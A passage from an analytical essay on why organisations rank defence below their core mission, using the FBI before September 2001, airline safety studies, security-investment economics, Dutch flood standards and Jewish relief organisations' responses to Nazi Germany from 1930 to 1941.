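In a 1991 article on employees with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a reason why good management of the mission can damage defence. An employee spends t₁ hours on a task whose results her employer can measure and t₂ hours on one whose results it can't. She earns a salary plus a bonus of b for each hour's worth of measured results. In the simplest version of the model, the two tasks are equally tiring, so the burden of her work depends only on the total hours, t₁ + t₂. People don't mind a certain amount of work,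 so suppose this burden is lowest at 40 hours a week.

Without a bonus, she works 40 hours and has no reason to prefer either task. If the employer asks for 30 hours on the first and 10 on the second, she has no reason to refuse. Once there is a bonus, an hour on the first task earns her b and an hour on the second earns nothing, while both are equally tiring, so she does best by spending all her hours on the first, however many she works. Even a small bonus therefore ends work on the second task completely, and a larger one mainly leads her to work longer.

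Suppose the bonus leads her to work 50 hours, all on the measured task. If each of those hours is worth 1 to the employer and 10 hours of the other task are worth 30, a plain salary gives the employer 60 (30 from each task), while the bonus gives it 50, before subtracting the cost of the bonus. The employer should offer no bonus, even though it can measure the first task perfectly. If the 10 hours were worth only 15, the salary would give 45, and the employer would do better with a bonus costing less than 5, even though she would then neglect the other task.

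The effect is usually milder in practice because employees care about their work and few tasks are perfect substitutes. As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the jobs so that some people do the measurable work for a bonus and others do the rest for a salary. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* similarly advises companies with both social and commercial aims to use specialised units when the two aims need separate activities and different skills. The article adds that firms with performance-based pay find it easier to manage the drawbacks of having several goals. That fits the model only if the pay rewards more than the goal that is easiest to measure.

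Defence is an extreme case of work that is hard to measure, because its result is a loss that did not happen. In the earlier table, spending £300,000 a year on security cut the charity's annual chance of a breach from 20% to 6%. If the chance is independent from year to year, a charity with this security has a 73% chance of getting through five years without a breach, while a charity that spends nothing still has a 33% chance. A director who looks back on five quiet years therefore has only modest evidence that the money achieved anything, even though it was well worth spending for the group as a whole.

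When dangers are rarer, quiet years provide almost no evidence that the security works. If both risks were ten times smaller, the chance of five quiet years would be 97% with the security and 90% without it. The head of security also gets blame more easily than credit, because even the well-defended charity suffers a breach in 6% of years. But the head of the relief programme can report how many families received food.

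### The FBI before September 2001

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) led counterterrorism inside the United States, so it could hardly expect another agency to do the work. The most detailed account of its priorities is *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States*, a statement of initial findings that the 9/11 Commission's staff presented in April 2004. The staff drew on interviews in Washington and six field offices, and on earlier reviews by Congress and by the Justice Department's inspector general.

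In May 1998 the FBI issued a five-year plan that for the first time made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority, but it did not move its staff to match. Spending on counterterrorism had tripled in the mid-1990s but stayed fairly constant between the financial years 1998 and 2001, while al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies and attacked the warship USS Cole. By 2000, twice as many FBI agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism. On 11 September 2001, about 1,300 agents worked on counterterrorism, equal to 6% of the FBI's total personnel.

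The FBI's reward system resembled the one in Holmström and Milgrom's model. It rewarded agents according to statistics on arrests, indictments and prosecutions. Counterterrorism produced fewer prosecutions, so agents regarded it as a backwater. Field offices often took people off counterterrorism to cover major criminal cases, so the number working on it was often below even 1,300. The 16-week course for new agents included three days on national security.

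Some managers tried to change this. Dale Watson, the first head of the FBI's counterterrorism division, thought the bureau might have to hand much of its drug work to the Drug Enforcement Administration to free up agents. Most FBI managers opposed such a fundamental change, and no budget before the September 11 attacks included it. Watson told the 9/11 Commission that trying to carry out his strategy was the hardest thing he had ever done. Senior managers in the operational divisions also resisted the analysis division that the bureau set up in 1999, partly because they feared losing control and resources.

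These details are better evidence than the two-to-one ratio, since drug cases might just need more people. It is harder to explain why an agency would declare a new first priority and then leave its staff where they were. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said it was difficult to tell field executives to do more counterterrorism work without giving them additional resources. A manager under residual funding would be expected to reason this way, keeping staff on existing work and waiting for new money to pay for the new priority.

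But the FBI did not set its own budget. Former officials blamed Congress and the White House budget office, which they said did not fully understand what counterterrorism needed. In May 2001 the Justice Department issued budget guidance that listed gun violence and drug trafficking as priorities and did not mention counterterrorism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the Bush administration, says the FBI asked that year for 248 counterterrorism agents and support staff ($28 million), 54 translators ($5.1 million) and 200 intelligence researchers ($20.8 million). On 10 September, Attorney General John Ashcroft rejected the acting director's appeal for more counterterrorism money.

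The requests show that the FBI's leaders wanted more counterterrorism work, but not that they would have given up anything for it. Ashcroft's predecessor, Janet Reno, told the commission that the bureau never seemed to have enough resources for its many responsibilities and so needed to put counterterrorism first, and that Freeh seemed unwilling to move people from areas such as violent crime. Reno and Freeh were each defending their own record, but the staffing figures are closer to her account.

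It is less certain that better funding would have prevented the attacks, because legal rules restricted what intelligence agents and criminal prosecutors could tell each other, and more agents would not have changed those rules. The evidence supports the mission view as an explanation of how the FBI allocated its staff, but does not establish how much that allocation reduced safety.

### Airlines that are short of profit

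Airlines offer a test with many more organisations. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve's *Safe or Profitable?* (2019) found that airlines responded more strongly to a poor safety record when their profit was low. If profit came first and safety got what was left, airlines that were missing their profit goals should have responded less.

*How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study that combined data on the fleets of passenger airlines around the world with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, to see whether airlines sold aircraft afterwards. Replacing a fleet is expensive because an airline usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident, compared with 29% for those with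 high profits. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve attribute this to concern about survival. Another crash might put a weak airline out of business, while a prosperous one could probably survive the scandal. Managers who fear for their company therefore respond most strongly to the goal they think its survival depends on, which in aviation can be safety.

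The result counts against residual funding as a general rule, but it does not show that poor airlines are safer. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve points out that top managers decide which aircraft to sell, while people further down may save money in ways that reduce safety slightly. He and Gaba accept that airlines' safety records tend to get worse when profits are low. A board could replace a suspect model while a maintenance manager at the same airline trims his budget. Aircraft sales are also an imperfect measure of concern for safety, because a struggling airline that loses passengers after a crash may need fewer planes.

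Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) examined accidents at all large American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). He found that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target and, as BYU reports, lower the further it was from the target in either direction. A fixed order of goals would explain why risk falls once an airline is comfortably above its target and managers can turn to other things, but not why it also falls far below the target. Perhaps managers concentrate on profit most when a little more effort would reach the target, and start to worry about survival when it is out of reach. Serious accidents are so rare that any pattern in them deserves some caution.

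Outside aviation, financial trouble can have the effect we would expect from residual funding. *Content and process* describes research on companies that received public ratings of their governance, or how well their boards and shareholders controlled them. Companies with both poor profits and a poor rating were the least likely to adopt the practices that the ratings rewarded. A bad governance rating is less likely than a crash to destroy a company.

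The mission view therefore needs qualifying. Leaders short of money seem to protect whatever they believe the organisation needs to survive, which may include defence. An airline suffers badly when passengers die on its planes. But a relief charity that loses its partners' files may survive quite easily, because much of the harm falls on people who have no say in its budget. Defence that mainly protects outsiders would then be the most exposed to cuts, as much because of who bears the loss as because of the mission.

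### What would refute the view

Critics can fairly object that an organisation's "mission" can be defined after the fact to fit whatever it did. Had the FBI put most of its agents on counterterrorism, one could have said that protecting the country had always been its core mission. When airlines respond to accidents, one can say that safe flight was always part of theirs. Drug enforcement is an even more awkward case for this view. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of most drug work, and the bureau received general authority over drug crime only in 1982. Less than twenty years later, its managers were defending that work as part of the agency's established business.

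An observer can avoid this by identifying the mission before looking at the spending. An official statement of purpose is poor evidence, because an organisation can easily include safety in one, as some AI companies do. Better evidence comes from which results win people promotion, which figures funders ask for, and what leaders protected the last time money ran short. At the FBI, an observer could have seen in 1998 that all these signs pointed to criminal cases.

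If the mission is fixed in advance, several findings could count against the view. Suppose income fell for several years while the danger stayed the same. If organisations typically cut defence by no larger a percentage than mission spending, the claim that defence gets only what the mission leaves over would be wrong. It would also be wrong if leaders regularly took money from the mission when the danger grew and income did not. And if organisations raised defence spending to the best level for the group as soon as everyone had to pay a share, without changing what they rewarded or measured, free-riding would be enough to explain the earlier shortfall. NATO's shared facilities came fairly close to this last case.

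The FBI's response to the attacks is harder to judge. According to GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the bureau permanently moved about 550 agent positions out of its drug programme, more than 80% of the field positions it reassigned. The auditors found no conclusive effect on federal drug enforcement, though their data were limited. So the FBI could change its priorities, possibly with little harm to drug enforcement. Someone who believes in a fixed order of priorities might reply that the attacks had changed the FBI's mission. That reply is convincing only if the FBI also changed how it promoted and rewarded agents. If it moved the agents but still judged them by arrests, its leaders had put defence ahead of the mission.

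## The view that a low ranking can be right

The free-riding and mission views are both proposed explanations for why organisations under-invest in defence. But an organisation that ranks defence low may not be under-investing, because the money may do more good in its core mission. This can be true even when the danger is real and the possible loss is large.

### What the same money would do elsewhere

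Suppose an organisation could lose £200 million in an attack and has a further £1 million to spend. In its core mission, the money would do £1 million worth of good. To do as much good in security, it would have to cut the chance of the loss by half a percentage point. If it cut the chance by only 0.2 points, it would save £0.4 million on average, so the mission would be the better use. Security would be the better use if the cut were 1 point, which would save £2 million on average.

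Now suppose that four other organisations would each lose £200 million in the same attack, and that the security spending protects all five equally.

| Cut in the chance of loss | Saving to the organisation | Saving to all five | Better use for the organisation | Better use for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | £0.1 million | £0.5 million | Mission | Mission |
| 0.2 points | £0.4 million | £2 million | Mission | Security |
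| 1 point | £2 million | £10 million | Security | Security |

With a cut of 0.2 points, the low ranking is right for the organisation but wrong for the group. With a cut of 0.05 points, it is right for everyone, and a rule that made all five contribute would waste their money. The value of the mission matters too. If £1 million of relief work did £3 million worth of good for the people it reached, it would do more good in total than spending the money on the 0.2-point cut.

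African health ministries faced a choice like this when governments feared that bird flu would cause a pandemic. *Preparedness for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Pandemic in Africa* (2007) objected that ministry staff had spent many months on pandemic planning instead of their routine work, while their countries could not make full use of proven tools such as antiretroviral drugs and insecticide-treated bednets. The paper accepted that a pandemic could do great harm, and that a short diversion might be acceptable. Its case is persuasive because the other use of staff time was so concrete, but settling the matter would require an estimate of how much the planning reduced the danger.

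Responding to a threat that has already arrived can also take resources away from other work. *Addressing budget reduction and reallocation on health-related resources during COVID-19 pandemic* (Diptyanusa and Zablon, 2020) describes countries that interrupted malaria work by moving money and staff from malaria control to the COVID-19 response.

### When more money buys little protection

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the last, and that the firm cares only about its average result. For two broad classes of relationship between spending and breach risk, they found that the best amount to spend is never more than 37% of the loss the firm would expect without that spending, and is usually much less.

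A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose the expected loss is £1 million and each £100,000 of security removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. With spending z in millions, the total cost is z + e^(−kz), where k measures how well the security works. This is lowest at z = ln(k)/k, or at zero if k is below 1. The maximum of ln(k)/k is 1/e, or about 0.37.

| Remaining risk removed by each £100,000 | Best spending |
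|---|---|
| 5% | £0 |
| 10% | £50,000 |
| 24% | £368,000 |
| 50% | £279,000 |
| 90% | £136,000 |

Low spending can be right because the defence works badly, or because it works so well that a little is enough. Gordon and Loeb show that, under some assumptions, a firm should spend little or nothing on protecting its most vulnerable information. Protecting it can be so expensive that the firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

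The 37% limit is easy to misuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to an organisation's controls on AI agents and concludes that spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. That conclusion is too strong, because a £900,000 barrier that completely removes an expected loss of £1 million is worth buying, even at 90% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets from their model.

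The limit also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. Without security, the charity in the first section had an expected loss of £400,000, and the group as a whole had an expected loss of £1.6 million. The best spending for the group was £300,000, which is 19% of the group's expected loss but 75% of the charity's own. A finance director who applied the limit to the charity alone would therefore find it extravagant.

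Gordon and Loeb do not treat their limit as proof that firms spend enough. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that they and their colleague Lei Zhou have restated the limit for attacks that use AI. It adds that counting the costs to customers, partners and national security can help correct chronic under-investment.

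Dutch flood defence is better evidence that a shared defence can already be adequate, because the calculations cover the whole country. Economists there have worked on the problem since the flood of 1953, when the mathematician David van Dantzig tried to calculate the best height for a dike. His formula was still in use half a century later, according to *optimal safety standards dike ring areas*, a study by the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB.

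In 2008 a Dutch government committee recommended raising the legal standards of flood protection at least tenfold, to make up for growth in population and wealth since 1953. The dike improvements would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, compared the costs with the benefits and found that higher standards were worthwhile in only three critical regions. Limiting the increase to those regions, which accounted for two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements, saved about €7.8 billion. In 2012 the responsible state secretary accepted the results as a basis for legislation.

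Kind (2014) found, in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, that more protection was needed mainly along the Rhine and the Meuse, and that existing standards in many coastal areas already seemed relatively high. Both studies' conclusions held across different values of their uncertain assumptions. The Netherlands as a whole was therefore not under-investing tenfold, although particular places needed more protection. But the Dutch state treats flood defence as a central duty, so the case is weaker evidence about organisations for which defence is a sideline.

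### Leaving defence to a specialist

An organisation may also spend little because somebody else does the work better. The Centre for Internet and Society's *economics of cyber security part iii* observes that private providers usually do much of the work of securing networks and software, because the tasks are complex and the providers have the skill. Suppose five charities would each have to spend £100,000 on a competent security team, while a specialist firm could protect all five equally well for £200,000. If they split the bill equally, each charity pays £40,000, which is 60% less than it would spend on its own team.

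The charities' total spending matters more than any one charity's budget, and so does how the specialist uses the money. OpenSSL's users also relied on a specialist, but it had one full-time employee. Leaders who say defence is somebody else's job should be able to name the organisation responsible and show that it has the means to do the work.

### When the threat is uncertain

Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to wait, though leaders often give it as one. Suppose they think £1 million of security is equally likely to cut the chance of the £200 million loss by 0.2 or 1 percentage points. On average it would save £1.2 million, which is more than the £1 million gained by spending the money on the mission.

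Waiting makes sense if the organisation can learn which figure is right. Spending on security at once gains £0.2 million on average compared with spending on the mission. If the organisation knew the right figure first, it would buy security only when it was worth £2 million, gaining £1 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or £0.5 million on average. A study that gave the answer would therefore be worth up to £0.3 million, provided the attack did not come first. But an organisation that cites uncertainty and does nothing to reduce it cannot justify waiting for long.

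Even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify heavy spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who decides how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even if the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. The paper compares this with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and calls the under-investment colossal.

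The calculation does not fully support the conclusion. The planner is choosing between a risky future and one in which a good outcome is certain, so the 10% is the price of removing the danger completely, which nobody can actually buy. The result shows that a great deal of spending could be worthwhile if it worked, but not how much safety the next million would buy. If the next million bought almost none, a low ranking could be right even for a danger of this size.

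### Protection as a by-product of the mission

A budget can also understate defence because work done for the mission protects people too. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, studied joint products, where one purchase gives the buyer a private benefit and everyone a shared one. Suppose one unit costs p and produces β units of private benefit and γ units of shared benefit. If the buyer values these at v and w per unit, it keeps buying until p = βv + γw. The buyer still ignores what the shared benefit is worth to others, but the private benefit gives it another reason to buy.

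In the free-riding example, each of the five equal organisations gained 100 × ln(G) from the group's total spending, G. Together they spent 100, though 500 would have been best for the group. Suppose each also gains 100 × ln(q) from its own spending, q. One more unit is then worth 100/G + 100/q to the organisation that buys it, so each spends 120 and the total is 600. The same unit is worth 500/G + 100/q to the group, so the best total rises to 1,000. The five therefore spend 60% of the best amount, up from 20%.

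Cornes and Sandler use this percentage as an index of "easy riding", their term for contributing something but less than the right amount. In this example, the private benefit keeps the index at or above 50%, whereas without it the index falls towards zero as the group grows.

The gap may even shrink in a larger group if the private and shared benefits make each other more valuable, since a member might then spend more when others do. Cornes and Sandler expected this in NATO after it changed its strategy, which they date to 1973, because the new strategy made conventional and nuclear forces more useful together. They report that a test on nine allies strongly supported the idea.

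The private benefit can be the core mission itself. If the ICRC had bought new software to trace missing people faster, and the software had also closed the flaw that the hackers used, its accounts might have shown no extra spending on defence. In the earlier example, an organisation has £1 million to spend and four others are at risk. Spending the money on security cuts the chance of the loss by 0.2 points, which is worth £2 million to the group. Spending it on the mission is worth £1 million in itself. If the mission work also cut the chance of the loss by 0.1 points, that by-product would add another £1 million, and the two options would be equal. If the by-product were only 0.02 points, the mission would be worth £1.2 million to the group and security would still be better.

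Anyone who argues that an organisation's core mission itself protects against a shared threat, as AI companies do when they claim that safety research needs frontier models, has to say how much protection it provides. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument that AI can threaten humanity's survival only if human frailty plays a part, and that people already have other reasons to reduce the relevant frailties. On this argument, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper treats that last step as open to debate, with good reason. People who reduce a frailty for other reasons will tend to stop when those reasons are satisfied, which may be well short of what the larger danger requires.

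### Judging a past ranking

A low ranking looks worse after a disaster than before it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and an invented case about a drawbridge built by the city of Duluth. An operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood costing $1 million. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's rule, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability. By that rule, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

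At a mock planning hearing, 24% of students would have hired an operator. Other students heard almost the same evidence at a mock trial set after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no measurable difference.

The students each decided alone, and a trial prompts people to assign blame, so the gap may differ for historians or inspectors. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that part of the error may come from people underrating dangers that have not yet occurred. The students at the planning hearing were therefore not necessarily right.

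*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do. Suppose the charity in the first section either spent nothing on security and had a 20% yearly chance of a breach, or spent £300,000 and had a 6% chance, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. After a breach, the probability that it spent nothing rises to 77%. After a year without one, it falls only to 46%. But a breach doesn't show whether the £300,000 would have done more good in relief work.

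The high cost of the COVID-19 pandemic does not by itself show that earlier doubts about preparedness were foolish. *The COVID‐19 pandemic* (2020), written early in the outbreak, when governments were already spending trillions of dollars to support their economies, called the view that contingency planning is not cost-effective fundamentally flawed because it generally leaves out the full cost of a crisis. That criticism is fair where people had underestimated the loss. But the case for preparedness in 2007 also depended on how likely a pandemic then seemed and how far planning would have reduced the harm, and neither can be judged from the size of the bill in 2020.

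Hindsight can also make a precaution look more wasteful than it was. *The devil’s in the detail* (2025) argues that the vaccine alliance Gavi, in an advance commitment to buy Ebola vaccine, bought too much and paid too much for a disease with a relatively small burden, wasting money that diseases with a higher burden needed. The price may well have been too high. But a small burden afterwards does not prove that the purchase was a mistake, because the vaccine was also insurance against larger outbreaks that could have happened.

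A fair judgement of a low ranking starts with records made before the outcome, which can show how likely leaders thought the danger was, which defences they could have bought, and what they expected the mission to achieve with the money. Leaders should also be judged on what they could easily have found out, because otherwise they could excuse any neglect by not asking. It also helps to know whether other people with the same information ranked the danger higher. The disputes over rescue between 1942 and 1944 depend partly on such evidence.

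### What each view predicts

An observer can test whether a low ranking was right by comparing the organisation with similar ones that spent more, or with itself after it raised its spending. If the extra money bought safety worth much more than what the mission lost, the ranking was wrong for at least some of those at risk. A rise in spending after a disaster is harder to interpret. Leaders may have started paying attention to a danger they already knew about, as the mission view suggests, or may have learned that the danger was greater than they had reason to think.

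| View | What should raise spending on defence | What extra money would have achieved before then |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation leaves the cost to others | Compulsory or joint payment | Much for the group, less for the organisation that paid |
| The core mission decides what gets funded | A visible shock or a changed internal target, without any joint arrangement | Possibly much, even for the organisation itself |
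| The low ranking is right | News of a greater danger or a better defence | Little, compared with what the mission achieved with the money |

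## Jewish organisations and the Nazi threat: mission, misjudgement or lack of means

Between 1930 and 1945 Jewish organisations repeatedly had to weigh the danger from Nazi Germany against their other work. Their knowledge and means changed from one decision to the next, so an explanation that fits one decision may fit another poorly. Their purposes also differed. Some relieved poverty abroad, one defended the legal rights of German Jews, and the Zionist bodies were building a Jewish national home in Palestine.

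### Eastern Europe first

On 29 January 1933, the day before Adolf Hitler became chancellor, Mark Wischnitzer reported on the past year's distress among Jews around the world. He was general secretary of the Hilfsverein, a Berlin charity that helped Jews abroad, especially in eastern Europe. He listed troubled communities in the Soviet Union, Poland, Romania, Subcarpathian Ruthenia and Lithuania, but not in Germany.

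About a dozen organisations claimed to look after Jews in other countries. They included the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee (JDC), which sent American donations to communities in distress, and the Board of Deputies of British Jews. Most of their leaders seem to have shared Wischnitzer's ranking. The exception was Leo Motzkin of the Comité des Délégations Juives, which represented Jewish bodies at the League of Nations. He thought the German Jews' case was as urgent as the others.

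The leaders had plenty of warning. In June 1932 a Jewish journal in Paris compared Hitler's Third Reich to an active volcano, and after the July election German Jews reported a bomb at a synagogue in Kiel and a grenade attack on a shop in Upper Silesia. But about nine million Jews lived farther east, and little more than half a million lived in Germany. One economist estimated that income per head was six times higher among German Jews than among Polish Jews. Polish economic policy was pushing Jews out of their trades, and Jews in Romania faced violence too. And the Nazis had lost votes in November 1932.

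The ranking was a sensible guide to spending relief money. German Jews gave more to charity abroad than they received, so a dollar would have relieved less hardship in Berlin than in Poland. The JDC also had very little to give. Ginzberg (1942), in *Report to American Jews*, a study of the main American relief funds, found that the JDC's spending fell below $350,000 in 1932, although it had collected more than $13 million a year in 1919 and 1920. He explains that the JDC shrank because it thought the emergencies were over and local communities could pay for their own recovery. But its leaders were reporting growing destitution in eastern Europe at the time and spending their reserves to keep up, so the Depression seems a likelier reason for the cuts.

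The larger mistake was misjudging the danger. Many leaders divided the Jewish world into countries of "higher" and "lower" culture. They associated persecution with the second group and expected Germany's lapse to be brief. Their plans relied on emigration to the west, protection by the League and relief from richer communities, all of which required western states to remain liberal. Planning for a Nazi government would have cost little, so neither free-riding nor a shortage of money explains why they didn't do it. Their missions may have contributed to the misjudgement, because people who had spent a decade working on chronic poverty naturally looked for more of it. Hebrew newspapers in Palestine also gave most of their coverage to eastern Europe, and treated German Jews mainly as people who had been wrong to believe in assimilation.

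### Two organisations inside Germany

Two Jewish organisations in Germany faced the same Nazi threat but had different missions. The Centralverein deutscher Staatsbürger jüdischen Glaubens (Central Association of German Citizens of the Jewish Faith) existed to defend Jews' civil rights, so defence against the Nazis was its core mission. The much smaller Zionist Federation of Germany existed to win support for a national home in Palestine.

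The Centralverein took antisemites to court, published rebuttals of their claims and collected reports of attacks, including an attempt on the life of its own representative in Königsberg. From 1929 it also ran a disguised office in Berlin, the Büro Wilhelmstrasse, which supplied democratic parties with anti-Nazi material without revealing its source. The Zionist Federation had no similar operation. Its leaders believed that antisemitism would persist as long as Jews lived as a minority and that arguing against it was largely futile. They concentrated on fund-raising for Palestine, Hebrew education and training for emigrants. This contrast is based on the two bodies' activities because comparable accounts of their spending are lacking.

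A court victory for the Centralverein protected the Zionists' rights too, but the Zionists mostly doubted that such defence was worthwhile. Their mission explains this doubt better than free-riding does, because a free-rider wants the defence and hopes that somebody else will provide it. They may also have been right to doubt it, in which case there was little under-investment to explain.

The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Jews made up less than 1% of the population and could do nothing about unemployment, which *Jewish Responses to the Nazi Threat, 1933-1939* (Edelheit, 1994) puts at 5.6 million at its peak. Courts could punish Nazi publicists but couldn't stop people from voting for the party, which after January 1933 controlled the police and soon the courts. Doubling the Centralverein's budget is unlikely to have changed the result, since the democratic parties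 also lost despite having far more members and money than any Jewish body.

The Zionists' own work protected people as the kind of by-product that Cornes and Sandler described. Palestine became one of the main refuges for German Jews. Under the Haavara (transfer) agreement, which Zionists negotiated with the Nazi regime in 1933, emigrants could take part of their property there in the form of German goods. Most who left by other routes arrived almost penniless, according to Edelheit. The Zionist Federation deserves only some credit for foresight, because before 1933 it was preparing a small number of settlers for Palestine rather than planning for a mass flight.

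### Pressure on the Nazi government

Once Hitler was in power, organisations abroad tried to change his policies. They had an early success in Upper Silesia, where a 1922 convention between Germany and Poland guaranteed everyone equal rights regardless of race or religion. Two lawyers for the Comité des Délégations Juives helped Franz Bernheim, a Silesian Jew, write a petition to the League of Nations, which received it on 12 May 1933 and upheld it on 31 May. Germany then exempted Silesian Jews from its antisemitic laws until the convention expired in 1937.

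The lawyers hoped to follow this with many more petitions, but the campaign failed. Edelheit blames disunity among Jewish organisations, the weakness of the League and every country's refusal to sponsor their cause. The League's weakness was probably enough by itself to defeat the campaign. Germany had signed no general treaty protecting minorities, and it left the League that year.

Free-riding should have been a greater problem for the boycott of German goods that began in early 1933. A merchant who stops selling German products loses the trade himself, while any effect on the Nazis benefits everyone who fears them. The New York department store Macy's agreed to the boycott in principle, but only after orders placed before 1 March were completed. People in Poland were more willing to accept the lost trade. Warsaw's two leading Yiddish newspapers told readers for months not to buy German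 goods, although many Jewish merchants did business with Germany. After Poland signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in January 1934, the Polish government banned publicity for the boycott.

Several leading Jewish organisations opposed the boycott, including the American Jewish Committee and, officially at least, the Board of Deputies. They said they feared reprisals against German Jews and accusations of divided loyalty, and didn't want to give the Nazis evidence for their claim of a Jewish world conspiracy. These reasons had little to do with cost. Edelheit suspects they really objected to any public action, because they preferred to work privately through governments. If so, their view of how such an organisation should behave mattered more than any hope of leaving the boycott to others.

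Germany's trade surplus fell from 1,072 million marks in 1932 to 667 million in 1933, and became a deficit of 284 million in 1934, which could have encouraged the boycotters. But by 1936, with the boycott still going on, Germany had a surplus again, of 550 million marks. About forty clearing agreements, under which Germany exchanged goods without using foreign currency, protected its exports to the Balkans and eastern Europe. Edelheit concludes that Jews lacked the economic power to damage German exports in any country, except perhaps Poland. More unity would have strengthened the boycott, but probably not enough to matter.

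### The JDC moves its money to Germany

Relief organisations could at least change their own budgets, and they did so quickly. Between 1920 and 1933 the JDC allocated 13 times as much money to Poland as to Germany, or 2.5 times as much per Jewish inhabitant. In 1934 it allocated six times as much to Germany as to Poland, or 42 times as much per Jewish inhabitant.

Other organisations acted similarly. The Hilfsverein, which had left Germany off its list in January 1933, now helped German Jews learn new trades and emigrate. By 1936 the central organisation of German Jews was receiving about $1 million a year from Jewish organisations abroad, nearly 60% of its budget.

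The JDC also changed how it spent its money. For twenty years it had helped Jews adjust to the places where they lived and had not encouraged them to leave. Ginzberg writes that it took up emigration work because nobody could adjust to the Third Reich.

The FBI, by contrast, made counterterrorism a top priority in 1998 but did not reassign most of its agents. The JDC took money from its established work without waiting for new donations, which is hard to reconcile with residual funding. This fits the third view better, because the JDC moved its spending when it learned of a greater danger. But this was an easy test, because helping German Jews was as much a part of the JDC's mission as helping Polish Jews, and its leaders only had to redirect relief from one country to another.

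The consequences fell on Polish Jews, a larger and much poorer community. By 1937, 38% of Jews in Białystok and 40% in Łódź depended entirely on local communal aid, which was itself running short. The writer Scholem Asch, who visited Poland for the JDC in 1936, reported that every second person was undernourished. Organisations also called Jews from Germany "refugees" and those from Poland "emigrants", and gave the refugees priority for emigration. Between 1933 and 1936, Jews left Germany at ten times the Polish rate. In 1938 Anshel Reiss, a Polish Jewish labour leader, complained that Jews elsewhere had forgotten Poland altogether.

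The JDC's decision caused only part of this hardship. Since the First World War it had spent about $24 million in Europe outside the Soviet Union, nearly 80% of it in six eastern countries. That was roughly $1.5 million a year for several million people. Even the full amount could not have offset the Polish government's campaign from 1936 to force Jews out of the economy, or Britain's restrictions on entry to Palestine. Palestine had taken 80% of Poland's 30,700 Jewish emigrants in 1935, but only 1,444 Jews from Poland entered it in 1939. However, the JDC often gave money on condition that the community raised a matching sum, so cutting its funding could also remove the incentive for local donations.

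Given what the leaders knew in 1934, moving a large part of the money to Germany was reasonable. A ratio of 42 to 1 per person is harder to defend. The first dollars sent to Germany presumably met the most urgent needs, and at some point another dollar would have done more in a soup kitchen in Łódź. It would be unfair, though, to judge the choice by the later murder of most Polish Jews, because in 1934 even the Nazi regime had not yet conceived of killing Jews across the continent.

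### Dividing the United Jewish Appeal

By the late 1930s, European relief, Palestine and refugees in the United States were competing for the same American donors. The JDC and the Zionists had already argued over a joint campaign in the mid-1930s. A columnist for the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) objected to the Zionists' claim to half the proceeds, pointing out that non-Zionists gave 80% of the money and that Jews in Palestine could afford to send relatives in eastern Europe an average of $125,000 a month.

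In 1939 the JDC and the United Palestine Appeal, which raised money for the main Zionist funds, combined their campaigns again as the United Jewish Appeal. They added a third beneficiary, the National Refugee Service, which helped refugees in America. A yearly contract divided a fixed sum among the three, and a committee then allotted anything above it. In 1941 the contract covered the first $8.8 million and the committee divided a further $2.8 million. The table combines the two stages, using figures from Ginzberg, the committee's director of research in 1941.

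| Allocated to | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas relief (JDC) | $8.65 million (57%) | $6.05 million (49%) | $5.55 million (48%) |
| Palestine | $4.00 million (26%) | $2.90 million (23%) | $3.33 million (29%) |
| Refugees in the United States | $2.60 million (17%) | $3.50 million (28%) | $2.73 million (23%) |
| Total | $15.25 million | $12.45 million | $11.60 million |

The 1939 allocations were about $700,000 more than the campaign raised. Even so, donors gave about twice as much as in 1938, when the separate campaigns raised less than $7 million. Ginzberg attributes the increase largely to the shock of Kristallnacht, the pogroms in Germany in November 1938. Giving then fell for two years, while Germany conquered much of Europe and American Jews' incomes rose. Donors responding simply to the danger should have given more, so giving seems to have depended more on attention,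 which rose after a visible disaster and then faded.

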